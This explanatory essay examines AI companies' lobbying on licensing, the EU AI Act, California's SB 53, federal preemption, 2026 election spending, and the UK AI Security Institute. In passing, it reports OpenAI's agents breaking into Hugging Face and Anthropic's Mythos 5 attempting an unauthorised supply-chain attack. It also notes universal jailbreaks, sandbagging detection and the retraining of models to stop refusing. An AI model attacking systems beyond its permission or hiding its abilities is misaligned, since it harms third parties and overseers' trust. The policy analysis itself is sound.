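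Critics sometimes leave out the exemption Altman proposed for smaller developers. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source developers and researchers working at a smaller scale. The easiest threshold to set, he said, would be the computing power used to train a model, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups below the threshold could proceed "with a different framework". GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

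The licence would therefore have been little threat to a small firm making a modest product, but more of a threat to a firm trying to overtake OpenAI. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he did not want the scheme for "what these models are capable of today", so OpenAI could probably have kept selling GPT-4 without a licence. OpenAI's next model and a challenger's would both have needed one. But OpenAI said it already had 100 million ChatGPT users, and it could have relied on income from that business while officials decided, whereas a start-up waiting for the same decision might have run out of money.

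Altman also promised to send Ossoff's office a list of capabilities that might require a licence. When Kennedy asked who would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman said OpenAI would be happy to recommend people. A regulator that used OpenAI's list and hired people OpenAI recommended might still do a good job, but it would start out seeing the industry much as OpenAI does.

Marcus, who testified beside Altman, had no reason to protect OpenAI. He told the senators that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "trust us", and asked why anyone should. But he also wanted the government to review AI systems before their wide release, as it does with medicines, and he wanted an agency that could recall products. He based the need for review partly on the number of users, saying that somebody should check a product before it reaches 100 million people. That standard would have required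 a review of ChatGPT, which Altman's threshold would have exempted. Since both men wanted a reviewer, the difference between their thresholds is better evidence of Altman's self-interest than his support for a licence is.

In 2026, after leaving Google DeepMind, Turner made a proposal much like Altman's. He wants governments to license major training runs and monitor large computing capacity, but leave start-ups and smaller laboratories free to build practical applications. So people outside the companies can arrive at the same policy for their own reasons, and they may be right, though the policy could still protect incumbents.

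Incumbents also disagreed with each other. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same hearing that no new agency was needed. She wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI according to their risk, not the technology itself. IBM sells AI to other businesses and has no consumer platform, so this approach may have suited IBM just as licensing may have suited OpenAI.

Altman didn't keep pressing for strict rules either. When he next testified in Congress, in May 2025, at a hearing about beating China, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow America down, according to Fortune (2025). If he had wanted licensing mainly to hold off rivals, it would have been odd to change his tone just as he gained more of them. A simpler explanation is that he adjusted his message to what Washington wanted to hear. This fits his record better than a long-term plan to close the market, but it gives leaders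 another reason not to rely on his advice alone.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Senator John Kennedy that he owned no shares in the company and was paid enough for health insurance. That does not settle whether his warnings were meant to help OpenAI, because a chief executive can want his company to succeed without owning shares in it.

### Vance, Washington and open models

Vice-President Vance complained in Paris that incumbents sought rules that suited them. This is Stigler's mechanism, and it deserves to be taken seriously whoever raises it. But an administration that believed this should have been wary of writing rules with incumbents. By 2026, Trump's officials were discussing a working group in which technology executives and the government would examine how to oversee AI. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the group would consider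 government review of powerful models before release, an idea some of Trump's officials had mocked during Biden's presidency. Meanwhile, officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency.

A licence could damage competition most by restricting open models. Since nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded, an agency might reasonably refuse to license any open release above the threshold. Altman said he did not want to stop the open-source community, but his exemption covered only less capable models, and more open models would exceed the threshold as they improved. Refusing to license them would have hurt Meta far more than OpenAI. It would also have hurt the universities and small firms that build on free models because they cannot afford to train their own.

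Companies that release open models have also used public-spirited language to protect themselves. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how Google asked the European Union in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act because it was "critically important to AI innovation". The final law exempts open-source systems, except for certain uses such as high-risk ones. Yew and Judge note that open source has no settled definition, which gives companies an incentive to supply one that suits them. Meta calls its Llama models open-source, and several news outlets have repeated the label, although others dispute it. The argument for keeping models open may be sound, but like the extinction warnings, it comes from companies with a stake in the outcome.

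### Safety work in place of law

Yew and Judge's larger argument is that companies use safety work to avoid binding rules, which is almost the reverse of the complaint about licences. Their framework comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing services such as Napster. Wu distinguished two ways of reducing the burden of a law: designing a product so that the law is hard to apply to it, and changing the law itself. He had lobbying in mind as the way to change a law, but Yew and Judge argue that technical work can change it too.

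Yew and Judge take safety evaluations as an example. A company describes these tests in its safety framework as rigorous enough for deciding when stronger safeguards are necessary, but when a legislature proposes a law, the company says the science behind the tests is too young. Amodei wrote of a Californian bill in 2024 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and universities then help to develop the science, partly with the industry's money, and their participation makes the voluntary system look more respectable. Yew and Judge compare this to "backburning", in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land so that a wildfire has nothing left to burn.

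Both of the companies' statements can be true. A test may be good enough to make an engineer cautious but too unreliable for a court to base a fine on. But tests that are too immature to support a law can't reassure the public that no law is necessary. A legislature could require companies to run and publish the tests without yet setting the score at which a model fails.

Yew and Judge have a similar worry about methods for preventing misalignment. Some companies now use AI to supervise other AI and describe the absence of people as an advantage. If such a system fails, it may be harder to say which person was responsible. In one document, European Parliament staff described one such method as ensuring that an AI follows its rules, which presents a design goal as a result.

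Yew and Judge show that safety work can take the place of regulation and that companies have cited it when arguing against particular rules. They do not claim that any of these techniques fail, or that companies adopted them in bad faith, which makes their case more careful than a charge of conspiracy but also harder to test. A stronger claim would require finding a law that legislators abandoned because of safety work.

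The AI Now Institute is less cautious. It saw the American AI Safety Institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that companies had persuaded the government to regulate AI "in lockstep with and led by industry-centered expertise". It adds that much of the industry then "pulled out the rug" by fighting even a narrow California bill aimed at the largest developers. On this view, companies welcome concern about extinction if it leads to meetings and tests, but not legal duties.

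### Who pays the people who warn?

Independent scientists and campaigners also need money, and wealthy donors have provided some of it. The National Interest's *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership* repeats press reports that a "billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington" and that "Silicon Valley doomers" were shaping British policy. The article blames this network for new rules and AI safety institutes, which it considers a threat to American leadership.

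The complaint about donors resembles the one about companies that pay for research, and neither group answers to voters. But a donor with no stake in an AI company does not make money from a licence, and is more likely to be sincerely mistaken than self-interested. Officials can guard against such mistakes by also consulting people who are supported by other donors or by none.

Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a reply from the safety side, points to the money spent against regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen was spending millions on a campaign that suited his firm's AI investments, and IBM and Meta had their own lobbyists. The article argues that people who worry about extinction and people who worry about present harms are fighting each other while large companies oppose rules that both groups would want. This is a fair point about whose interest is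 more direct, but it does not answer the complaint, because having well-funded opponents does not show that a donor's influence is good for the public.

The two sets of critics also contradict each other about the American AI Safety Institute. The AI Now Institute treats it as a sign that companies lead policy, while The National Interest treats it as the work of a lobby that holds companies back. Both could be partly right if donors and developers drew on the same small circle of experts. Otherwise, at least one of them has inferred who controlled the Safety Institute from its own dislike of the result. The Safety Institute's budget, its staff's previous employers and the drafts of its agreements would be much better evidence.

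## What rules have the companies supported and opposed?

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked American senators to license the most capable AI models. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had asked European officials not to class its models as high-risk. Companies risk little by publicly calling for regulation, so it is more useful to look at how they responded to particular rules while lawmakers could still change them.

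People usually explain the companies' lobbying in one of three ways, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

| If companies mainly want to | They should support | They should oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Keep rivals out | Costly rules that fall on newcomers | Exemptions for small firms |
| Avoid rules | Voluntary terms, light penalties | Binding rules on their own products |
| Reduce a danger they believe in | Binding rules that cost them most, including a power to stop a release | Loopholes for their own models |

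Many laws are a poor test of a company's motives. A company that accepts a law that costs it little may believe in the law's purpose, or it may hope to prevent a stricter one. The most informative rules would cost a large company a lot and spare its smaller competitors, because a company that wants to keep out competitors or avoid regulation has little reason to support them.

### OpenAI in Brussels

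The European Union's AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring software. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told the European Commission they were worried that general-purpose models would be classed as high-risk. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes what followed, using official records that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests.

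That September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", the company argued, although people could use the model in high-risk ways. A proposed amendment would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work. OpenAI wanted to rely on a duty to label AI-generated content instead of the amendment. It also asked officials to exempt modest uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description, and to let companies update a model quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment.

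OpenAI's objection to the amendment was partly reasonable. Any good language model can write a paragraph that looks human, so the amendment could have put a tool for writing birthday cards in the same category as one that rejects job applicants. But OpenAI asked officials to drop the amendment rather than narrow it.

The European Parliament approved its version of the law in June 2023 without the amendment. Lawmakers had also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions, which an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Parliament's version set a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments, for "foundation models", the large models on which other products depend. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this new category.

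Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for". The changes did match OpenAI's main requests, but that doesn't prove OpenAI caused them, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google seem to have wanted fewer duties for themselves, rather than rules that would keep rivals out. In Brussels, OpenAI fought a high-risk label, even though it could have afforded the resulting paperwork more easily than a start-up. Microsoft and Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on businesses that apply a model to a risky task. These businesses are often smaller than the model's developer, so this would have moved costs onto smaller firms, but they are mostly the developer's customers, and a developer gains little by burdening them.

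Altman's positions in Washington and Brussels were more consistent than they looked, because in both places OpenAI accepted more regulation of future models than of its current products. He told US senators that he did not want a licence for what models could already do, and in Brussels his company was protecting models it already had. Within days of the Senate hearing, he said in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the warning.

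### Mistral and the European champions

In 2023, 78 per cent of senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI were with corporate interests, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day.

That November the French, German and Italian governments circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the law to regulate AI systems and their uses instead. Euractiv (2023), which saw the text, reported that the governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation" of the models through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Developers would publish technical data sheets with the results of bias studies and each model's intended uses, and a European body would draw up guidelines, according to Agence Europe.

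A critique on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, blamed the plan on pressure from two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and dismissed it as "lofty ethical principles" that nobody outside the companies would check. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the two companies' lobbying "tipped the scales". Both had access to their governments, but France and Germany also had their own reasons to want successful AI companies and might have taken the same position without much persuasion.

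The final AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, so the three governments did not get everything they wanted. Critics say the campaign weakened the Act's duties, which is plausible.

Mistral and its supporters argued that lighter rules would help Europe compete with American technology companies. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* later reported that Mistral had been negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while lobbying. A European company may need an American partner's computers and customers, but lawmakers weighing the argument about European independence would have wanted to know about the talks.

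Mistral's opposition alone can't show which explanation is right. It was a newcomer in 2023, and a newcomer should oppose a costly rule whether it dislikes all rules or fears this one will protect its larger rivals. The incumbents' behaviour is more informative. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) uses internal documents to argue that the big technology companies were also trying to limit the rules on foundation models. If the incumbents had thought these rules would protect them from Mistral, they should have supported the rules.

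In a later playbook for European policymakers, Mistral AI still calls for "simplifying regulation without sacrificing values". It also asks for public and private investment in infrastructure built in Europe.

### California and SB 53

American companies first had to deal with the states, because Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI. In 2024, Amodei objected to a Californian bill on the grounds that the science of testing was too young for prescriptive rules. His objection suited Anthropic, whether or not he was sincere.

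In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for federal preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) quotes the company's complaint that state AI laws risked "bogging down innovation". By the article's count, more than 781 AI bills were pending in state legislatures, so a company could reasonably fear conflicting duties. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported that month that leading AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China.

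Four months later Scott Wiener, a Californian state senator, expanded his bill SB 53 to require transparency from the largest AI companies. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the new provisions to a group of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, and issue a report before deploying a model. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente con Hugging* puts the maximum penalty for a violation at $1 million, which is less than half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

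Lawmakers also promised to protect employees who report dangers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. A narrower law helps companies, but the amendments are not evidence of who asked for them.

Reporters disagree about whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls it a law the company fought. Diario TI points out that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom did not mention SB 53 by name. In it, OpenAI asked him to align California's rules with federal and international ones and warned about the cost of fragmented regulation. The letter was hardly support for a bill close to passing, but OpenAI's later request to strengthen the law is better described as "a change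 of emphasis" than as a reversal.

By June 2026 OpenAI publicly supported SB 53, California's AI safety law. On 22 August, a month after disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it asked the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get around other organisations' security, and to protect their own systems throughout development.

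This proposal is the clearest case of OpenAI asking for a binding rule that would apply to itself. A company that only wanted to avoid rules could have apologised and promised to do better. However, OpenAI had already tightened its monitoring after the breach, so the proposal would have required it to continue what it had already started, while competitors that monitored less would have had to catch up. The proposal fits a sincere concern about the danger, but it could also have reduced the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's new precautions, and either motive could lead to a good law.

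### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois went further than California with SB 315, which adds independent audits of what frontier developers disclose. OpenAI supported it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, presents California, New York and Illinois as states building a common standard. He calls this "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar laws and Congress later adopts them nationally.

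Lehane also warned of "policy creep" if states added other requirements to the shared core, and he did not want them to manage serious national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. Under his approach, states could require a developer to publish its tests and hire an auditor, but the federal government would examine dangerous models. His reason is fair, because states have no access to classified intelligence about biological weapons. But if Congress fails to act, neither level of government would have a legal duty to examine those models.

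On 9 September 2026 OpenAI endorsed two Californian bills on AI auditors. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* describes both. SB 813 instructs a state agency to write criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks, but does not itself require developers to hire one. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and requires them to be independent and objective. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers.

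Neither endorsement reveals much about OpenAI's motives. The legislature had already passed both bills, and Newsom signed them the day OpenAI announced its support, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. That support would have been more useful before the legislature voted. OpenAI acknowledged that it had declined to endorse some of the bills in the past and said it had changed its mind because of recent advances in AI.

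### A national law that replaces state laws

The endorsements were part of a larger appeal. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before adjourning. Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He called for common tests, independent assessments, stronger security and clear rules for reporting incidents, but did not name a bill.

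The request included replacing state laws, although the post does not use the word "preempt". Lehane says that states should keep legislating "until Congress acts" and refers readers to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The blueprint asks Congress to "preempt state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. The company's general policy agenda, OpenAI (2026), published the next day, repeats the condition. States would keep their powers over other subjects, including child safety, energy and education.

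The condition makes this a better offer than the one OpenAI made in 2025, because state laws would survive until a federal law replaced them. But the effect would depend on the federal law. Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed or a single standard that they may not, and OpenAI wants a single standard for frontier safety. A strict one would give every American at least the protection that Californians have now, while a weak one would prevent California from requiring more. Companies would then have to persuade only Congress, rather than 50 state legislatures.

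Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, concludes that OpenAI's positions on state and federal law are consistent once one asks "who holds the pen". The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI released its blueprint when Washington "was searching for a federal approach", the day after the White House issued its June order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Busy lawmakers are likely to start from whatever detailed text is available.

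The blueprint would require the companies with the most advanced models to pay for a yearly independent audit and protect unreleased models from theft, with "enforceable consequences" if they failed to comply. OpenAI also rejects blanket protection from liability for severe harm. The blueprint would exempt small developers, and in the September post Lehane added that frontier policy should not become a way to restrict open models. Both positions are evidence against the idea that OpenAI wants to use regulation to keep rivals out.

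But OpenAI would keep control of the most important decision, whether to release a model. Under the blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, would eventually examine the most capable ones before their release. It could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and the embarrassment might stop a reckless release. But companies have broken and weakened pledges since 2024, so embarrassment might not be enough.

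In 2023 Altman proposed an agency that could refuse or withdraw a licence. OpenAI now wants a weaker regulator than that, although it describes AI as more dangerous than it did then. One argument for the change is that CAISI is young, and a slow or mistaken veto could stop hospitals from getting a useful defence against hackers. But Congress could require approval only for models that fail an agreed test, so most releases would not need it. In September Lehane wrote that governments should set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, without saying who would enforce them.

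The Hugging Face breach changed one of OpenAI's requests. In June, OpenAI wanted companies to report critical incidents involving "deployed models", which might not have covered agents in an internal test. By September, it also wanted companies to be required to notify victims promptly when a model breaks into their systems during development or evaluation. OpenAI knew that this requirement would have applied to its own recent incident.

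### The 2026 elections

AI executives and investors also gave money to elect the people who would write these laws. They mostly used super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks with opposite aims dominated AI-related political spending in the 2026 congressional elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their totals.

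| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

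The results overstate Leading the Future's influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The groups had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores.

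Bores had written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for a Democratic nomination in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Together these figures are slightly higher than Sledge's total. Bores lost in June. OpenAI announced its support for the RAISE Act the same month, while Leading the Future, which was funded by OpenAI's president, Brockman, was campaigning against Bores. Brockman gave the money himself, so OpenAI can say that it did not pay for the campaign. But legislators considering similar laws were bound to notice what had happened to Bores.

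Brockman, an OpenAI executive, gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2026. He planned to give another $25 million but withdrew the plan after strong objections from OpenAI's employees. Outside critics had not influenced his political spending in this way.

The industry's largest general election effort was for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Graham, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's own share at over $4.1 million. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost.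 That count presumably covers contested general elections and excludes the safe seats in the table.

The other side lost the Bores race but did well elsewhere. Voters elected Wiener, the author of SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, to the House of Representatives, both with Public First's support. The money alone doesn't account for these wins, because Democrats did well across the country and an NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than help it.

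Campaign money doesn't guarantee a politician's agreement. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. But the group may not need the support of most legislators to block a federal law, because a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate as well as a majority in the House. The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the same point about the 60 votes after the election.

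Leading the Future's spending is consistent with a wish to avoid rules. Public First's spending could reflect sincere concern about the danger, since stricter laws would cover Anthropic, whose head, Amodei, gave the group $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. However, Anthropic promotes itself as the careful developer, and it would gain if the law made carelessness expensive for its competitors.

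Elon Musk spent over $445 million, far more than both networks together. He owns a frontier developer, but he also owns companies with other business before the government, so his donations are little help in explaining AI policy.

### Which explanation fits?

| Company | Period | Position | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2022–23, Brussels | Against a high-risk label for its models, for lighter duties | Avoiding rules |
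| OpenAI | May 2023, Washington | For licences above a threshold | Keeping rivals out, or concern about the danger |
| OpenAI | 2025 | For overriding state laws | Avoiding rules |
| OpenAI | June to September 2026 | For binding tests and audits, against a power to block releases | Partly concern, partly avoiding the costliest rule |
| Microsoft and Google | 2022–23, Brussels | For moving duties to the firms that apply models | Avoiding rules |
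| Mistral | 2023 | Against binding rules on foundation models | Avoiding rules, or a newcomer's fear of barriers |
| Anthropic | 2024 | Against prescriptive rules while testing was immature | Avoiding rules, or honest doubt about the tests |
| Anthropic and Amodei | 2026 | Money for groups that want stricter rules | Concern, or an advantage over less careful rivals |

The wish to keep rivals out is the weakest explanation for the companies' positions. Incumbents fought the European rules that would have burdened start-ups, and OpenAI's later proposals exempt small firms and protect open models. But those exemptions, like the one in Altman's licensing proposal, would not help a challenger trying to overtake OpenAI. No company has yet had to choose between two laws that differ only in whether new frontier developers get extra time to comply, which would test this motive more directly.

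The companies' wish to avoid rules explains most of their record up to 2025. It explains less of what OpenAI did in 2026, when it asked for binding duties that it could have resisted. But OpenAI had several reasons to change at once. Its agents had attacked another company, the public had turned against the industry, states were passing laws anyway, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to investors, who prefer predictable rules. In May, before the breach, Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) had summarised Lehane's view as that AI companies need "light regs, contracts". OpenAI could have written the September post either because it had become more frightened of its own models or because it had decided regulation was inevitable.

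Most of the evidence for 2026 also comes from OpenAI's own publications, where it chose what to emphasise. The European documents are more revealing because OpenAI wrote them for officials and a journalist had to request them. Drafts and letters from the American negotiations would be similarly useful, especially any that showed what OpenAI said about the power to block a release. Wiener will soon be able to propose that power in Congress, and the companies would then have to support or oppose a specific bill.

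## How can governments learn from companies without letting them set the rules?

Governments that want to control frontier AI will still need information that only its developers have. But they can take less of it on trust by hiring their own testers, consulting scientists with no stake in the answer, questioning companies alongside their critics, and having outsiders check the companies' claims. Each of these measures limits some of the ways companies can influence policy, but not all of them.

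### Britain's own testers

Suppose again that a developer runs ten safety tests and tells a minister only about the eight reassuring ones. A government with its own testers can run the other two. Britain has had such testers since 2023, now at the AI Security Institute.

In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute listed £66 million in yearly funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, calls the institute the best-funded agency of its kind and puts the budget of its American equivalent at $10 million a year. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

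With this money, the institute has tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its director (Beaumont, 2025). Working with OpenAI and Anthropic, staff found dozens of weaknesses in the companies' safeguards against biological misuse, including new "universal jailbreaks", methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. They also experimented with ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute found last spring that models from both companies could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled hacker, who would need about 20 hours.

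In December 2025 the institute published trends from its first two years of testing, which the government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Publishing the findings lets legislators and other governments use them, and makes it harder for a minister to ignore an unwelcome result.

The institute is part of government, but its staff have close ties to the industry. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Ian Hogarth, the investor who ran the original taskforce, still chaired the institute in mid-2026. The institute makes officials less dependent on what companies choose to tell them, but it does little about the movement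 of people between government and industry.

The institute also does research with companies whose models it tests. Under a partnership that began in late 2025, it shares data and publishes papers with Google DeepMind. A scientist who is writing a paper with a company might hesitate to call its model dangerous. But the institute was working closely with OpenAI and Anthropic when it found the holes in their safeguards.

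Government testers can also make the mistakes they look for in others. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an investigation of its own failure in an incident where Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted, without authorisation, a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on).

### Access by permission

Eastern Eye points out that the institute cannot approve or ban a model. The institute also has no legal right to see one. Developers were slow to hand over their models in 2024, and in September 2026 the institute lacked access again, possibly because of a foreign government.

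No organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it, according to a letter from the institute quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American officials had tested them. It cited two anonymous sources, one a senior administration official.

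On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name them all. He said the testing had required weeks of talks with the American government and the companies. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his warning that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

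A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. A company that had also received a request from the White House would then have to choose between the two governments, and it might side with the White House. But the institute would have more than goodwill to bargain with. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) suggests that government institutes probably get better access than private testers because companies that refuse risk tougher rules. That threat becomes less believable each year that a government does not legislate.

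Company money can create another kind of dependence. In the October package, the government gave £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the lab up to twice as much at face value, £200 million, in credits for using their models. The lab's job is to detect biological threats rather than to judge AI models, which limits the conflict of interest. The same gift would be much harder to defend if it went to the AI Security Institute, which does judge models.

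The industry also wanted the institute to have more public money. The trade association techUK says in *Budget Bytes* that it had asked for this in its budget submission. Its members may value a competent tester, or they may prefer a tester without powers to a regulator that has many.

### Should the tester also be the regulator?

Araujo and colleagues studied the first three AI safety institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, and saw advantages in their lack of regulatory powers. A small technical body can hire quickly and avoid political fights, and a company may show more of an unfinished model to researchers who cannot fine it. Another agency can regulate with the institute's advice. This separation also limits the harm if the testers become too friendly with a company, because they do not decide whether it has broken the law.

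Araujo and colleagues also give the opposing argument, that an agency that does both jobs can write more technically sound rules because the people who understand the models are on its staff. The European Union's AI Office does both. They acknowledge a worry that friendly voluntary testing may make a government less willing to regulate.

That worry applies particularly to Britain, because separating the tester from the regulator helps only if there is a regulator, and two years later nobody there regulated frontier models as such.

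In October 2026, members of parliament asked companies what they would do if the institute or the security services warned them about a model. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports the answers. Anthropic's representative said it would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. OpenAI's representative said it would treat a warning as a top priority and could stop training or deploying the model, or withhold it from release. Both added that they do not always control models that other firms host. These promises help, but the company would still decide whether the evidence was convincing.

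The MPs wanted more than that. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* sets out the committee's solution, which divides the work between three bodies:

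- Ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide how much risk society should accept.
- The institute supplies the technical evidence.
- A new regulator enforces the limits, with powers to pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service.

This division would stop a company from both defining acceptable risk and judging its own model against that definition. It could fail if companies told the institute less for fear of the regulator finding out, so the law would need to require them to inform both. The committee also hopes that Britain's skill in testing will support a large export industry in AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for others. The testers' best customers could then include the companies whose models they examine, which would give ministers a commercial reason to keep those companies happy.

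### Scientists who don't work for the companies

A government's own experts still answer to that government. An international scientific review, such as the International AI Safety Report, can draw on more countries and makes it harder for any company to choose which research reaches officials. Governments wanted the report to summarise existing research without recommending policies, and Britain's institute ran the first edition. Araujo and colleagues thought a later edition might gain legitimacy by working with the United Nations.

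The UN's scientific panel released its brief on the loss of human control about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. For leaders who wanted to respond to the breach, the brief was therefore more useful than the 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose evidence was older.

Experts at frontier developers should engage with the panel, as António Guterres has encouraged, because they know what happened in their own laboratories. But the panel's members need to write the conclusions themselves, and readers need to know which members have worked for a developer or taken money from one. Even a fully independent panel can only review research that exists, so if companies fund most of the work on a subject, the questions they leave unstudied will also be missing from the panel's review.

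Independent scientists can also decide what counts as a good test. This matters because a company that designs its own test can choose an easy one. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper, name four qualities that tests of general-purpose models should have:

- The result should reflect the model rather than the method. In one study the same test of difficult questions gave noisy results over ten runs.
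- The result should hold outside the laboratory. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads the model can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing.
- Other researchers should be able to repeat the test and get the same answer.
- Other institutions should be able to run it on their own equipment. This also reduces the cost of complying with a rule, which helps smaller developers.

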